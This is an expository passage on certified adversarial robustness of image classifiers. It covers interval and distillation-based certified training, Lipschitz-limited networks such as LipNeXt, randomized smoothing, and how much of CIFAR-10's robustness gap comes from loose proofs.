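Certified training pushes the network towards weights that keep its intervals narrow. Intervals ignore cancellation, so this rules out many weights that would be accurate and robust. Networks trained with linear relaxations have generally done worse than those trained with intervals, even though linear relaxations are tighter. One explanation is that tighter bounds change less smoothly with the weights. For instance, the slope of CROWN's lower line jumps from 0 to 1 when a ReLU's upper limit u passes |l|, and gradient descent works poorly with such jumps.

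Even with intervals, an untrained network's bounds are too wide to train on at the full radius. Training therefore starts with a radius near zero and gradually increases it, often while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified loss.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists for a radius of 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the difference was 17.5 points. Certified training usually lowers accuracy more than adversarial training does.

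### Mixing the two losses

Since one loss is too low and the other too high, a weighted average may come closer to the truth. MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, minimises

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss,

with α between 0 and 1. On the example network with a = 0.5, the weak attack's loss is 0.47 and the interval loss is 2.58. With α = 0.1 the average is 0.68, very close to the true worst case of 0.69. In general, nobody knows which α would match the worst case, so researchers try several values.

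The mixed loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately. Other methods mix at a different stage. CC-IBP averages the attacked margins with their lower bounds before computing the loss. SABR propagates intervals from a small box around an adversarial example instead of from the whole ball, and the size of the box serves the same purpose as α.

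Recent methods use distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for differences between the two networks' features, which are the values just before the last layer.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the networks' predicted probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

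(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x, student at x + δ) + α · interval loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The attack that finds δ targets the student, while the teacher sees the unaltered image. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the student's best margin between these classes is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The ordinary adversarial loss has no such target, because a larger margin always lowers it further. Melis and his co-authors suggest that a finite target makes the objective smoother.

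The student must be trained on attacked images for this to work. In a separate test without the interval loss, Melis and colleagues trained students to match a teacher only on unaltered images. At 8/255, the student's accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher than the teacher's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.5%, compared with 42.5% for the teacher.

### Current accuracies on CIFAR-10

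The table compares these methods, with all figures in percent. "Clean" is the accuracy on unaltered images, "attacked" is the share still classified correctly under AutoAttack, and "certified" is the share proved robust. The first five rows use a seven-layer convolutional network. SortNet instead uses an architecture that limits how fast its scores can change with ℓ∞ distance. The certified figures in the first row are based on only 500 images.

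| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0 |
| Intervals only | 67.5 | – | 56.0 | 48.5 | – | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 68.7 | 63.2 | 54.2 | 36.1 | 35.1 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | – | 56.9 | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |

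Mixed losses have clearly helped at 2/255, where they give much higher clean and certified accuracy than interval training. AD-CERT certifies slightly more images than CC-Dist, but its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points. Most of the increase came from their CC-Dist result being worse than De Palma's, so the choice of teacher or settings probably matters as much as the method.

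At 8/255, seven years of work on ReLU networks has added less than a percentage point of certified accuracy to interval training. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tested whether better tuning would change this. They gave each method 300 trials per benchmark and looked for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, all the methods performed similarly, and plain interval training was among the best when clean accuracy mattered most. At 2/255, tuning improved several older results. For example, a method that combines intervals with CROWN gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy.

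Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of tuning a method's settings on the test set. When they used separate validation images, every method did worse. Small differences in published certified accuracy are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, even though each certificate may be valid.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Another approach is to design the network so that a lower bound requires no verifier at all. Suppose that an input change of ℓ2 size d can move the network's whole list of scores by at most L·d. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·L·d, because the two scores may move in opposite directions. This gives

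ε*(x) ≥ (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which replaces √2 with 2^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent of the chosen norm. If L = 1 and the two highest scores differ by 0.5, the certified ℓ2 distance is 0.35. Computing this distance takes one ordinary pass through the network.

The formula is of little use on a network not designed for it. In the example network, L is 2.06, so the certified distance from the origin is 1/(√2 × 2.06) = 0.34, about a quarter of the true distance of 1.33. In a deep network, L is usually unknown, and the product of the layers' limits tends to be far too high an estimate of it.

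The usual solution is to make L at most 1 in every layer, which keeps the product at most 1. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice for the linear steps, because they preserve the length of every vector and so waste none of the allowed change. Designers have three main ways to get them:

- **Penalty:** the training loss includes a term that grows as a weight matrix departs from orthogonality. This leaves the matrix only approximately orthogonal.
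- **Formula:** training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the network uses an orthogonal matrix computed from it, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ.
- **Restricted steps:** the optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Training must also produce large margins, or the certified distances will be valid but tiny. One loss for this is max(0, √2·L·ε − margin), which reaches zero when the formula certifies the example at radius ε. L matters as much as the margin, as an example from Brau and colleagues shows. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the decision boundary was only about 0.07 away. A network with L = 1 had a certified distance of 0.24 for the same image.

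In principle, such a certificate can be exact. Suppose a two-class classifier has a single score that is zero on the boundary and changes at a rate of at most 1. The size of the score is then a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If the size also grows at a rate of exactly 1 as the input moves away from the boundary, it equals the distance. Researchers call networks designed to approach this property signed distance classifiers.

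Most Lipschitz-limited networks have been fairly small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed two sources of computation that had kept them small. It trained orthogonal matrices with restricted steps and replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which preserve length as orthogonal matrices do. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a design from 2025. The last three columns show certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii, and "generated" means training also used images from a diffusion model.

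| Network | Parameters | Training images | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | with generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | with generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra images helped more than extra parameters at the largest radius. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues used networks with two billion parameters. One had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. Another, trained for radius 1, had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

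These ℓ2 radii are small compared with the ℓ∞ radii above. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.43, slightly more than the largest radius in the table, and changing them all by 8/255 gives 1.74.

A certificate of this kind depends on the accuracy of L. The power method, a common way to estimate how much a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues also warn that LipNeXt trains in reduced numerical precision, so its Lipschitz limit depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no finite Lipschitz limit. No transformer yet has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

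### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing imposes a limit by adding noise to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its standard ℓ2 radius in 2019. The method starts with any base classifier and defines a new, smoothed classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier would choose most often if we added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

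1. Classify a small number of noisy copies of x, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw a large new sample of noisy copies, and count how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate class. A new sample is necessary because the votes that selected the candidate would give a biased estimate.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true probability.
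4. If p is above one half, report the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, report no result.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326, so σ = 0.5 gives R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16 in ℓ2.

The formula follows from a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the candidate's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The candidate keeps its majority as long as its probability is above one half, where Φ⁻¹ is zero. Since Φ⁻¹ of the probability is Φ⁻¹(p) at the original input, a perturbation needs an ℓ2 norm of at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p) to bring it down to zero.

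The example network still predicts A about 98.9% of the time when noise with σ = 0.5 is added to the origin. If 100,000 samples give exactly that share, the lower bound on the probability of A at 99.9% confidence is about 98.8%, which gives R = 1.13.

This certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Suppose a few extra ReLUs made the original network predict B in a thin strip where x1 is between 0.3 and 0.3001. The original network's ℓ2 distance would fall from 1.33 to 0.3. But fewer than one noisy copy in 10,000 would land in the strip, so the smoothed classifier's certified distance would still be about 1.13. Anyone who relies on the certified distance has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input for each prediction.

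The certificate also holds only with the stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones on average. In deployment, the prediction is also an estimate from a finite sample.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.91, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify. Doubling the radius with the same σ would take about 500 trillion samples. A larger σ raises the limit in proportion, but the added noise also obscures more of the image for the base classifier.

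Smoothing works with networks that no verifier could handle, because it uses only their predictions. A Lipschitz-limited network needs a restricted architecture, but its certificate takes one forward pass to compute and doesn't depend on chance.

### How much of the gap is loose proof?

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The highest certified accuracy at that radius in the comparison above is SortNet's 40.4%, which is 35 points lower. These are different networks, and most of the gap arises before any verifier runs. The gap therefore doesn't show that attacks miss a third of the adversarial examples or that proofs fail on a third of robust images.

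The results of Melis and colleagues show this more clearly, because their teacher and student have the same architecture.

| Network | Clean | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's most robust | 93.6% | 75.3% | – |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT's student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The student's certified accuracy is low mainly because it misclassifies 46% of the images without any change and AutoAttack breaks another 17%. Proofs already cover almost all the remaining images, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.9 percentage points.

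The teacher's attacked accuracy is 5.3 points higher than the student's. Training for proofs lowers attacked accuracy by roughly this much, unless AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples on the teacher than on the student. The remaining 33 points are the gap between the teacher and a much larger network, and extra data may also account for part of that gap. Brau and colleagues report that another leading model, with 74% attacked accuracy, was trained on 300 million generated images.

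Loose proofs matter more at 2/255. The teacher withstood AutoAttack on 72.4% of images and the student on 68.4%, and the verifier certified the student on 65.1%. The student's certified accuracy is 7.3 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack, and 3.3 of those points come from images on which the student withstood the attack but the verifier did not certify it.

Almost every image that survives the attack on the teacher is undecided, so the teacher's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from nearly zero to 42%. A figure near zero is unlikely, given results on another network. On the adversarially trained MNIST network in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, an exact verifier certified more than twice the share of images that a fast relaxation did. The 75.3% for the best RobustBench model is also only an upper bound.

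Loose proofs also have an indirect effect, which these subtractions don't isolate. Verifiers can't handle the most accurate robust networks, so certified training has to produce simpler ones, whose errors then count as real fragility. A tighter verifier might prove almost nothing more about today's certified networks and still allow researchers to train much better ones. At 8/255, De Palma suspects that ReLU networks themselves may be the limit, because SortNet achieves a higher result.
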